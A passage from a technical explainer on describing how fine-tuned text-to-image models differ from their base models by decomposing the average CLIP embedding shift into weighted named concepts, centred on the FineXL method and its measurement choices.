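# Explaining fine-tuned image generators by decomposing their output shift into concept vectors

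## The idea of explaining a fine-tuned image model as a weighted sum of concepts

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Anyone with a small set of images and modest computing power can train such a model a little further on them and publish the result. The new version's pictures look different, for example brighter, flatter or closer to one illustrator's style, but its publisher often does not say how they differ. One way to find out is to run the original and retrained versions on the same prompts, measure the average difference between their pictures, and express that difference as a mixture of named qualities in stated amounts, such as a lot of "vivid" and some "abstract".

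Most people who need such an explanation are choosing among models they did not make. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Deciphering Personalization*, report that individuals have uploaded more than 80,000 retrained text-to-image models to the sharing site Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) collected 9,948 complete models and 221,304 small add-ons from CivitAI, a site devoted to image generation, up to December 2024. Without an explanation, a user has to prompt the candidates one after another and compare the results by eye. Publishers can also use an explanation to check whether a model has changed in ways they did not intend, and then adjust the training images.

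Documentation seldom shows what fine-tuning added to a model. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) declare their training datasets, though that count includes models of every kind. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined 63,288 add-ons for image models on one large platform. About 21% carried a detailed training record. Another 45% recorded little more than the original model, the length of training and a single trigger word, which users include in a prompt to call up the new content. The information uploaders write themselves is no more reliable. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, describe missing or disguised trigger words and sparse sample images, and Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters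 for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, report the same problem with descriptions and tags.

Even a complete list of training images would not fully show how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. Training on the same vivid pictures for twenty steps or for two hundred produces models at different distances from the original, and training can also change content that nobody meant to change. A user wants to know how the model's outputs have changed and by how much.

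### What fine-tuning changes

Most open text-to-image models use diffusion or the closely related method of flow matching (Wang, Xu and Lin, *Monet*, 2026). Diffusion training adds random noise to real images until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the full mathematics. A network called a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that steer the removal of noise. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise is different, so a single picture from each of two models is weak evidence of how the models differ, and a comparison needs many pictures from each.

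Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model, the base model, on a smaller and usually stylised or subject-specific set of images. The result is the fine-tuned model. In full fine-tuning every parameter (every adjustable number in the network) may change, and the new file is as large as the old one. A cheaper method came from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who developed low-rank adaptation for language models. They leave a layer's matrix of parameters W₀ frozen and train only an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

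$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while an addition of rank 16 (the most common rank in the sample that Africa and colleagues collected) adjusts 32,000. Together, the trained matrices form a LoRA adapter, which users can store, share and swap separately from the base model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, Yuan and colleagues report that an adapter of rank 32 takes up about 25 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the whole model.

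As Yuan and colleagues point out, anyone who can run an adapter must already have its base model, so they can compare outputs with and without the adapter. This comparison may not be possible when someone uploads a complete fine-tuned model without naming its base model. Under 30% of the Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* name a base model, although some of the rest presumably have none.

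### Why a written summary seemed too coarse

A simple way to explain what fine-tuning changed is to show pictures from the original and fine-tuned models to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and ask it for the differences. Researchers had built several such tools before 2025. Wang and Gao object that the answers combine changes that a user would want to keep separate. For example, if a model's pictures have become both more vivid and more abstract, a summary such as "a modern artistic style" is accurate, but nobody could recover the two changes from it, and it would also fit many models that had changed in neither way.

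The summary also lacks amounts. Unless it includes a word like "slightly" or "very", it may be the same for a model that has barely changed and one that has changed a lot, so it doesn't help a user choose the milder of two models that both make images more vivid.

A simpler alternative is to ask the vision-language model for a list of aspects with a score for each, and Wang and Gao include this among the methods they compare with their own. These scores have no defined unit, so in principle a 7 for one fine-tuned model need not mean the same as a 7 for another. Whether this matters in practice has to be judged from the accuracy tests.

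Explanations made of pictures have the opposite weakness. A program can pick out the image features that most distinguish the new outputs from the old, but a person still has to name them. Wang and Gao give the example of a model fine-tuned towards motion blur. Software can find the blurred images, but people looking at them may still not notice that they all have more motion blur. So the aim is an explanation in words, with separate entries, each with a measured number.

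### Pictures and words in one space

The measurement relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that an encoder network produces to represent an image or a text. We can treat the list as the coordinates of a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A useful encoder gives similar coordinates to inputs with similar content, even to images whose pixels have little in common.

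The encoder should also place words and pictures in the same space. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, does this with one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained both together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders so that each image's embedding moved closer to that of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. Because the texts came from the open web and not from a fixed list of object categories, they could include words for mood, medium and style, which an explanation of a fine-tuned model is likely to need.

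"Closer" has an exact meaning here. The cosine similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results), and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling one of them doesn't change it.

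### The central equation

Suppose both models have drawn pictures for the same set of prompts, the probe prompts, and an image encoder has turned every picture into an embedding. Subtract the base model's average embedding from the fine-tuned model's average. The result is the shift vector **s**, an arrow that records which way the outputs moved and how far. Suppose also that for each of N named concepts there is a concept vector **c**, an arrow in the same space that stands for "more vivid" or "more abstract". The proposal is then to write

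$$\mathbf{s} = w_1\mathbf{c}_1 + w_2\mathbf{c}_2 + \dots + w_N\mathbf{c}_N + \mathbf{r}$$

where each weight w is a plain number and **r**, the residual, is the part of the shift that the concepts do not reproduce. For the model in Wang and Gao's example one would read it aloud as: the average change in the pictures equals so much of "vivid", plus so much of "abstract", plus a remainder without a name.

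Suppose embeddings had three entries instead of several hundred, with "vivid" as (1, 0, 0), "abstract" as (0, 1, 0), and a shift of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The weights are then 0.6 for "vivid" and 0.3 for "abstract", and the residual is (0, 0, 0.1). If fine-tuning had moved the images twice as far in the same direction, both weights would double, but the cosine similarity between the shift and "vivid" would stay at 0.88. The explanation therefore uses the weights, not the cosines, to measure how far the images moved along each concept.

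Any shift and any set of words satisfy the equation, because the residual is defined as whatever the weighted sum leaves over. With as many linearly independent concept vectors as an embedding has entries, the residual can be reduced to zero even if the words are irrelevant. The weighted sum explains the shift only if a short list of concepts leaves a small residual and the weight on a concept such as "vivid" matches how vivid the images have become. Both conditions depend on how the encoder arranges concepts in its embedding space.

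### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption about that arrangement is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal numbers. The standard example is older and comes from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one direction can represent the change of gender. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) illustrates how such directions might combine, with "Paris" as a sum of "France", "capital cities", "art" and other concepts, but probably not "baseball".

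People use "linear" for several properties, which *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates. The weakest is separability, which means that a flat boundary can divide the embeddings of vivid pictures from those of dull ones. Separability does not guarantee a consistent direction, meaning an arrow that turns dull into vivid whatever the picture shows. Additivity holds if the arrows for "vivid" and "abstract" add up to the arrow for "vivid and abstract". The central equation needs additivity because it treats a change in several respects at once as a sum of single changes. Wang and Gao require a slightly looser version, in which the arrow for the combined concept is a weighted sum of the separate arrows and the weights need not equal one.

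The weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, would be enough for the method to work if those features included the concepts in the explanation. The strong form, that networks represent every feature this way, is not required. But Lee and colleagues warn that evidence that a model represents one feature linearly does not carry over to other features or other models, and that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, place in the network, feature and set of test data. They also find that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools. Wang and Gao do the same, although they check additivity on four encoders. A user of their method would want that check for the encoder and concept words they are using.

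### FineXL, the fullest published version

Haoming Wang and Wei Gao of the University of Pittsburgh published their method, FineXL, in November 2025. The name is short for "fine-grained explainability in natural language". FineXL aims to name each way a fine-tuned model's pictures have changed and attach a number to it. Wang and Gao call the fine-tuned model "personalized", the shift vector a "divergence" between output distributions, and the weights "scores".

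FineXL first has both models generate images for the same probe prompts, then computes the shift vector from the images' CLIP embeddings. A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, compares pairs of images, one from each model, and proposes adjectives or short phrases for what has changed. To turn each proposal into a concept vector, CLIP's text encoder embeds the probe prompts with and without the concept, and FineXL takes the difference. It then drops any concept whose vector overlaps too much with those already kept, since "vivid" and "vibrant", for example, would describe the same part of the shift. Finally, it fits the weights that minimize the residual and keeps adding concepts until the residual falls below a set threshold or the proposals run out. The user receives a list of concepts with their weights.

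None of these steps requires training a network or access to the image generator's internals. FineXL needs only the generated images, so it can also be applied to generators that do not use diffusion, and Wang and Gao tried it on two of them. However, the explanation cannot include a change that the CLIP encoder does not capture or that the chosen probe prompts do not bring out.

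## Measuring how the outputs changed

Every later step works on the shift vector, so an error in it carries through to the explanation. To estimate it:

1. Choose a set of probe prompts.
2. For each prompt, generate an image from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model. Use the same random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) and the same settings for both.
3. Run every image through the same encoder.
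4. In each pair, subtract the base model's embedding from the fine-tuned model's.
5. Average the differences.

Wang and Gao define the result as an expectation, meaning the average over all the prompts one might draw:

$$V_{div} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\{\mathrm{Enc^{img}}[G_{personal}(t, z)] - \mathrm{Enc^{img}}[G_{base}(t, z)]\}$$

Here t is a prompt, z is the random noise, each G is a generator and Enc is the image encoder. For a sample of n prompts they give the formula

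$$V_{div} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\{\mathrm{Enc^{img}}[G_{personal}(t_i, z)] - \mathrm{Enc^{img}}[G_{base}(t_i, z)]\}$$

The formula omits the factor 1/n that would make the sum an average, although the paper's algorithm listing does divide by the number of prompts. Implementations should include the factor, because without it 200 prompts give a vector about twice as long as 100 prompts do for the same pair of models.

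Subtracting average embeddings predates FineXL. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average embeddings of two groups of 20 images and had a vision-language model put the difference into words. When the groups differed in an attribute such as medium, weather or time of day, the best description scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they differed subtly in content (people doing yoga against people meditating), it scored 0.12, compared with 0.61 for a method that worked from captions. They suggest that subtraction works when one group has an attribute that the other lacks, as with "clipart", whereas "cat" minus "dog" has no obvious meaning. Fine-tuning towards a style is closer to the case where subtraction works, because both models draw the same subjects and much of the subject matter cancels.

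### Seeds and settings

Matching the seeds does not change the shift that an unlimited number of images would give, but it usually makes the estimate from a limited number less noisy. After light fine-tuning, the same starting noise often leads both models to a similar composition. Subtraction then removes much of the variation that has nothing to do with fine-tuning. For any one coordinate of the embeddings a and b,

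$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

and matched seeds help to the extent that they raise the covariance, the last term.

With a fixed budget of images, it is better to add prompts than seeds. If the true change varies between prompts with variance σₚ² and between seeds with variance σ_z², then n prompts with m seeds each give an average with variance

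$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_z^2}{nm}$$

When nm is fixed, only a larger n reduces the error, so FineXL's algorithm uses one pair of images per prompt. Extra seeds are useful for studying how a model's outputs vary on a single prompt, and Qiu and colleagues use five per prompt to do this. *CARLoS* (Sarfaty, Haviv and colleagues, 2025) used 16 seeds on each of 280 prompts to compute the same average CLIP difference for 656 LoRA adapters. Each adapter required 4,480 images and about seven hours on one graphics processor.

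The size of the shift also depends on the LoRA adapter's scale factor, which users can turn up or down and which Sarfaty and colleagues kept at 1. When they varied it for ten adapters, the images generally changed more at higher scales, but the effect of some adapters levelled off and that of a few weakened slightly. So one can't assume that an adapter at a scale of 0.5 produces half the shift measured at 1.

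### Which prompts

Generic captions are reasonable prompts to start with. Wang and Gao compare encoders using captions from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Such captions seldom mention a style, so the fine-tuned model can apply its own, but they differ from much of what people ask image generators for. Sarfaty and colleagues instead had a language model write prompts in ten categories popular on CivitAI, including portraits, animals and fantasy. Some of these prompts already specify a style, such as a Baroque oil painting of a king, so an adapter that turns everything into an oil painting would change those images little.

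The choice of prompts can alter the size of the measured change. Dunlap and colleagues found that version 2 of Stable Diffusion produced more saturated colours than version 1 on both prompt sets they tried. On PartiPrompts, a benchmark set, average saturation rose from 110.45 to 112.61. On DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from actual users, it rose from 93.49 to 97.96, an increase about twice as large.

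Someone choosing a model for portraits should therefore test it with portrait prompts, while someone ranking many models needs one fixed, varied set of prompts for all of them. If an adapter has a known trigger word, it is worth measuring the shift with and without it. When the prompts include the word, the base model has to receive it too, or the measured shift will include the word's own effect.

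### Which encoder

Wang and Gao tested four image encoders that have matching text encoders (CLIP, ALIGN, OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP) and judged CLIP the best overall, partly for its text-image agreement. DINOv2 can also measure a shift, but it was trained only on images and has no text encoder, so its concept vectors would have to be built from images.

An encoder that responds weakly to style will miss much of what fine-tuning does. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared artworks with phrases of the form "an artwork in [style] style" and found that CLIP is somewhat sensitive to style but not fully suited to making fine distinctions.

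Some of CLIP's apparent sensitivity to style comes from telling individual artists apart. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) classified 320 paintings from four movements by looking at the five nearest paintings in CLIP's embedding space. The method was right 87% of the time, but only 77% when the neighbours could not include other works by the same painter. Accuracy fell from 94% to 90% for Impressionism and from 71% to 51% for Surrealism. In the extreme case of Arshile Gorky, the embeddings identified him as the painter 90% of the time, but placed his paintings in Abstract Expressionism only 20% of the time when his other works were excluded. A model fine-tuned on a painter like Gorky could show a large, clear shift that no general style word describes well.

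*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) compared encoders on 1,645 works by 89 artists. An encoder failed on an artist if another artist's works typically lay closer to that artist's collection than the artist's own works did. CLIP failed on 14 artists, SigLIP (another image-text encoder) on 12, and DINOv2 on 40. An encoder trained on style labels also failed on 12, though its typical margin was wider. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) found DINOv2 weak at retrieving images by style and strong at retrieving them by content. In Ashton's test, however, DINOv2 scored close to the smaller of two CLIP models on every movement except Surrealism, so its disadvantage depends on the task.

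CLIP or a similar encoder is the sensible default for stylistic fine-tuning, and DINOv2 is more useful as a second check for changes of subject. Sarfaty and colleagues warn that CLIP is weak on spatial composition and fine texture, so brushwork may have changed even if the CLIP shift is small.

### Whether to normalise

Raw CLIP embeddings differ in length as well as direction. Qiu and colleagues scale each one to length 1 before comparing images, Sarfaty and colleagues leave them unscaled, and Wang and Gao's formulas contain no scaling. Scaling can remove a shift entirely. For example, if fine-tuning moves an image's embedding from (10, 0) to (12, 0), the raw difference has length 2, but after scaling both points are (1, 0) and the difference is zero.

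Normalising the embeddings makes sense when the rest of the analysis uses cosines, which do not depend on length. Whether or not a user normalises, the concept vectors need the same treatment. A length threshold chosen for one option does not work for the other. Sarfaty and colleagues, for example, discard adapters whose average change is longer than 9.8, but two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The shift vector itself should not be normalised.

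### How many prompts are enough

Wang and Gao computed a shift vector from a very large sample of prompts, then used cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) to measure how closely shift vectors from smaller samples matched its direction.

| Training images | 10 prompts | 25 prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer data | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
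| WikiArt | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The style transfer images are ordinary pictures re-rendered in 50 styles, which differ mainly in texture. WikiArt contains paintings by 129 artists and is more varied. The distance of 0.29 for WikiArt at ten prompts is an angle of about 45 degrees, so ten prompts are far too few. At 100 prompts, the angle is about 14 degrees for WikiArt and 6 degrees for the style transfer data. Wang and Gao conclude that 25 to 50 prompts are enough for the simpler data and 100 to 200 for WikiArt.

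A milder fine-tune may need more. When the error is small, sampling theory gives approximately

$$\text{cosine distance} \approx \frac{\tau^2}{2n\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}$$

where **s** is the true shift and τ² is the total variance of the per-prompt differences at right angles to it. The distances in the table do fall roughly in proportion to 1/n. Because the length of the shift enters as a square, a model that has moved half as far needs four times as many prompts if the variation stays the same. The table also leaves open how accurate the length is, since cosine distance measures direction only, and whether the prompts were the right ones in the first place.

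### Telling a shift from noise

Two sets of images from the same model will have slightly different average embeddings if the seeds differ, so a measured shift needs a baseline. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model with itself, using the same prompts and new seeds, before examining any adapted model. It compared separate image features, not average embeddings, and the scores clustered tightly around the value for no change.

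The same control works for a shift vector. It requires a second set of images from the base model, generated with the same prompts and number of images but new seeds. The shift between the two base sets is due to chance, and repeating the comparison with several sets of seeds shows how long such a shift can get. If the fine-tuned model's shift is no longer than that, it can be treated as absent. Dividing each shift by the length of its own control also allows a rough comparison between encoders, whose raw lengths have different scales.

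The control is strict because it compares images with unrelated starting noise, whereas the fine-tuned and base images share theirs, so a small but real shift may fail the test. A more sensitive alternative is to randomly flip the sign of each prompt's difference, average the results, and repeat 1,000 times. If the differences have a common direction, the actual shift will be longer than nearly all the averages with random signs.

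A bootstrap can estimate how precisely the sample determines the shift vector, without any new images. Each resample draws n prompts at random with replacement from the original n, keeps all the images for a prompt together, and averages their differences to get a new shift vector. After 1,000 resamples, one can compute the dot product of each new vector with a concept direction, such as the one for "vivid", and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This range is more useful than an interval for each coordinate, because single coordinates of an embedding have no obvious interpretation. The fitted weights can have intervals of the same kind.

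Length is harder to handle because random error tends to make an estimated shift too long, and resampling adds more error. Frochte found a similar bias when bootstrapping the paintings. In a version of the test that compares works pair by pair, 20 artists failed on the full collection, but an average of 23.7 failed across 1,000 resamples. The intervals for individual artists were also wide, and only three of the 20 artists had intervals entirely on the failing side. A better way to estimate a shift's length is to average the dot products of the differences for every pair of distinct prompts. If the prompts and their seeds are independent, this average estimates the squared length without the upward bias.

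### What the average leaves out

Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average, however many prompts there are. Suppose a fine-tuned model makes daytime scenes darker, night scenes brighter, and all scenes slightly more abstract. With each change written as (brightness, abstraction), the outputs for five daytime prompts each change by (−0.4, 0.1) and those for five night prompts by (0.4, 0.1). The average change is (0, 0.1), so the explanation would include only abstraction, although brightness changed four times as much as abstraction did in every picture.

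Sarfaty and colleagues keep two extra numbers that help expose this. "Strength" is the average length of the individual differences, and "Consistency" is the average cosine between pairs of them. In the example, Strength is 0.41 although the average vector is only 0.1 long, and Consistency is about −0.05. Random variation between images also lowers Consistency, so a low value is a reason to look at the individual differences but doesn't prove that opposite changes have cancelled. Sarfaty and colleagues accept any adapter with Consistency above 0.041, which still allows changes that are, on average, almost at right angles to one another.

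Fine-tuning can also make the images more alike or more varied without changing their average. For example, a model fine-tuned on a few portraits might draw nearly the same face for every seed. To detect this, Qiu and colleagues compute the average cosine similarity between images that a model makes from one prompt with different seeds, and compare it with the base model's.

Other changes appear only for certain prompts. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compared two separately trained models, PixArt and SDXL-Lightning. PixArt tended to add flames when a prompt expressed strong emotion, and wet streets when it mentioned sadness or solitude. If fine-tuning introduced a change like the flames and one in twenty probe prompts was emotional, averaging over all the prompts would shrink the change to a twentieth of its size.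 Computing a separate shift for each group of prompts would recover the full change only if one group consisted of the emotional prompts. Laria and colleagues found that adapting a model can damage unrelated concepts while overall measures barely change, and finding those concepts requires a search over prompts.

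## Choosing candidate concepts and turning them into directions

The numbers in the shift vector don't correspond to named concepts, so explaining the shift requires a list of candidate concepts and a vector for each in the same embedding space. The explanation can only contain concepts from that list. If fine-tuning added film grain but "grainy" isn't on the list, the fit will leave that part of the shift in the residual or attribute it to listed concepts with similar directions, perhaps "old" or "dark".

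Candidate concepts can come from a vision-language model that compares the images, from a fixed dictionary of words, or from directions that a program finds in image embeddings and people name afterwards.

### Names from a vision-language model

Wang and Gao instruct FineXL's vision-language model to describe the differences between paired images in single adjectives or simple phrases, so that each answer covers one aspect of the change. They then pool the answers from many pairs. The instruction also has to specify what kind of change to look for. For models fine-tuned on faces, Wang and Gao ask about the subject's features, not artistic style.

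Wang and Gao tested the proposals on a synthetic dataset of images in 15 styles, each with a known description. They could not directly measure how well a list of adjectives fits a description, so they had a language model choose the matching description from 5, 10 or 15 options. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

| Model that proposed the concepts | 5 options | 10 options | 15 options |
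|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 93.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Random guessing would score 20%, 10% and 6.7%, so all three models did far better than chance. The differences between them are less certain. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests one trial per style. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen with 15 options would then come from two styles. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because Wang and Gao suggest using it for the matching. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

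The test is also lenient, because a list passes if it is recognisable as a whole. A list such as "cartoon, flat, cheerful, noisy" would probably still be matched to the description "cartoon style" even if the images were not noisy. FineXL gives each concept its own weight, so a wrong or missing concept matters more there than in the matching test.

The wording of the instruction had little effect on the final results. Wang and Gao had GPT-4o write a shorter and a longer version, then used these and the original to rank models that they had fine-tuned towards one style for different numbers of steps. With ten levels of fine-tuning, the average error was 0.7 levels for all three wordings. With five levels, it was 0.5 for the shorter version and 0.4 for the other two. The proposed concepts may still have varied more than the errors did, because a single concept that tracks the style is enough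 to rank the models.

Asking a vision-language model to compare pairs of images works least well for changes that are small in every picture but consistent across hundreds of them. In a single pair, the model could easily overlook a rise in saturation as slight as the one Dunlap and colleagues measured between two versions of Stable Diffusion. It can also propose an accidental difference, such as a dog facing the other way. False proposals do less harm than omissions, because the later fit can give an irrelevant concept a weight near zero but cannot add a missing one.

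### Words from a fixed dictionary

A fixed dictionary supplies candidate concepts without anyone first having to notice what changed. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) builds one to describe individual images. The method approximates an image's CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few words.

They took the words from the captions of LAION-400M, the image-text dataset used to train most CLIP variants. After removing sexual and other "not safe for work" samples, they counted the most frequent words and two-word phrases. If two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9, they kept only one. They also dropped a two-word phrase if its embedding was that similar to the average of its two words' embeddings, since the phrase added almost nothing. The final dictionary has the 10,000 most common single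 words and the 5,000 most common phrases.

Using the same dictionary for every fine-tuned model makes explanations easier to compare. If a vision-language model chooses the concepts instead, it may assign "vivid" to one adapter and "saturated" to a similar one, leaving the user to work out whether the two differ. But a dictionary of frequent caption words will lack many terms for uncommon techniques and art movements. The filter may also remove words for sexual content, which some users will particularly want to detect in a downloaded model.

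A dictionary for explaining shifts should contain words for both ends of a scale. Bhalla and colleagues found that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's embedding space, so moving away from "vivid" is not the same as moving towards "dull". Many concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. SpLiCE therefore allows only positive weights, so opposites like "day" and "night" need separate dictionary entries.

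Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, criticise fixed dictionaries on mathematical grounds. Suppose k true concepts generate a set of embeddings, so that A = Z\*C\*ᵀ, where each row of A is an embedding, the columns of C\* are the true concept vectors and Z\* holds the amounts. Let the columns of C_W be the dictionary's vectors, and let combinations of them always miss the true concept vectors by at least δ. They prove that

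$$\min_Z \lVert A - ZC_W^{\top}\rVert_F \;\geq\; \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta$$

The left side is the smallest total error that any choice of weights can achieve. On the right, σₖ(Z\*) is the k-th singular value of Z\*, which is large when the data vary a lot in all k concepts. So if the dictionary cannot express the true concepts, no choice of weights can remove the error.

Zhao and colleagues direct this result at SpLiCE, but it applies better to short concept lists. SpLiCE's 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span the whole 512-dimensional space, which makes δ zero and the bound trivial. Its errors come mainly from allowing only a few positive weights. A list of 20 or 30 concepts from a vision-language model spans only a small part of the space, so the bound is a real limit there.

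### Directions learned from images and named afterwards

The remaining option is to find the directions before looking for words. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few directions, which it learns during training:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_K\mathbf{d}_K$$

Here **a** is the embedding of an image, each **d** is a learned direction, and the activations z are positive for a few directions and zero for the rest. People then name a direction by looking at the images with the highest activations for it.

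In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on features from DINOv2, the image-only encoder. They took 10,000 captioned images, generated new images from the same captions with four models, and compared the autoencoder's activations on the real and generated images. The concepts that the models drew too rarely included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Those they drew too often included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and "shadow under animal", a phrase that a dictionary of one- and two-word entries could not contain.

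The same network can describe a shift between two generators. One computes the activations for every image, averages them separately for the fine-tuned and base models, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{s} \approx \sum_k \left(\bar z_k^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{d}_k$$

This has the form of the central equation, with the differences in average activation as the weights. A weight is negative when a concept's average activation falls after fine-tuning, even though activations themselves cannot be negative. The network should process each image's embedding rather than the shift vector, because it was trained on image embeddings and a difference between two embeddings may not resemble any of them. DriftScope also compares generators using a sparse autoencoder.

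Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without DPO, a form of fine-tuning on human preferences. They measured how far each generated image's activations lay from those of the real image with the same caption. The distances had a lower median and a narrower spread for the DPO version. The researchers reported only these overall distances, not which concepts had moved closer.

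Ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn different directions when training starts from a different random seed. To make theirs more stable, Bohacek and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of embeddings from the training data. They acknowledge that this constraint does not help with concepts the encoder represents poorly. DINOv2 had mixed results in the comparisons above, which makes it a questionable basis for explaining changes of style. A sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP embeddings would be a better choice for a stylistic fine-tune.

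Naming the directions is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues found directions in CLIP embeddings with a method that needs less computation than a sparse autoencoder. It extracts the main directions of variation in a set of images and rotates them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. To name a direction, a program ranks a pool of written descriptions by how far their embeddings extend along it. For a direction that they selected by hand, the top descriptions all concerned butterflies feeding. For a randomly selected direction whose top images showed screws, the descriptions mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. The pool described the object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so a direction for motion blur would probably have been named after an object that is often blurred.

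For a single pair of models, a vision-language model is the most practical source of candidate concepts, preferably with a standard list of style words added to its proposals. A fixed dictionary is better for comparing many models. A sparse autoencoder is worth the effort when the residual stays large and nobody can identify the missing concepts.

### From a phrase to a vector

Candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder already have directions, but candidates given as words have to be converted into them. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. One averages the embeddings of images that show the concept, and the other passes the concept's name through the text encoder.

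FineXL uses the text encoder, but on whole prompts and not on the concept's name alone. Wang and Gao write the difference between the prompts with and without the concept as

$$f(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\{\mathrm{Enc^{text}}[t_i \cup C] - \mathrm{Enc^{text}}[t_i]\}$$

where C is the concept and tᵢ ∪ C means the prompt with the concept added. The construction mirrors that of the shift vector, with the added word in the place of fine-tuning.

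A simplified example uses the prompts "a dog" and "a street", the concept "vivid", and embeddings with only three entries. The first entry measures how much the text is about dogs, the second measures how vivid the scene is, and the third is the same for every text.

| Prompt | Without "vivid" | With "vivid" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | (0.9, 0.1, −1) | (0.8, 0.6, −1) | (−0.1, 0.5, 0) |
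| a street | (0.0, 0.2, −1) | (0.1, 0.7, −1) | (0.1, 0.5, 0) |

In the first row, adding "vivid" also makes the text slightly less about dogs. This side effect is specific to that prompt and disappears in the average, (0, 0.5, 0). If "a dog" had been the only prompt, the concept vector for "vivid" would have included a small step away from dogs.

The formula again omits the factor 1/n, and this time the algorithm listing does too. The listing does average the shift vector, so with 100 prompts every concept vector would be 100 times too long and every weight 100 times too small. The concepts would keep the same order, but their weights would depend on the number of prompts unless the concept vectors were averaged as well.

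Averaging also makes the weights interpretable. If fine-tuning shifted the outputs by (0, 1, 0), the weight on "vivid" would be 2, because the images moved twice as far as the text embeddings did when "vivid" was added to the prompts. SpLiCE scales every concept vector to length 1, which would give the same shift a weight of 1, the distance moved in embedding space. Either convention works, but readers need to know which one an explanation uses.

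The concept can enter the prompt in several ways, such as "a vivid dog", "a dog, vivid" or "a vivid photo of a dog". *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar choice for a method that uses text vectors to find a concept in images, hides it, and measures how another vision model's output changes. With "a photo of", "a photo showing" or "an image of" before the concept's name, the correlation with reference measurements on photographs of faces ranged only from 0.605 to 0.634. These templates differ less than "a vivid dog" and "a dog, vivid" do, so it is safer to average over a few placements than to assume that placement doesn't matter.

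### The modality gap

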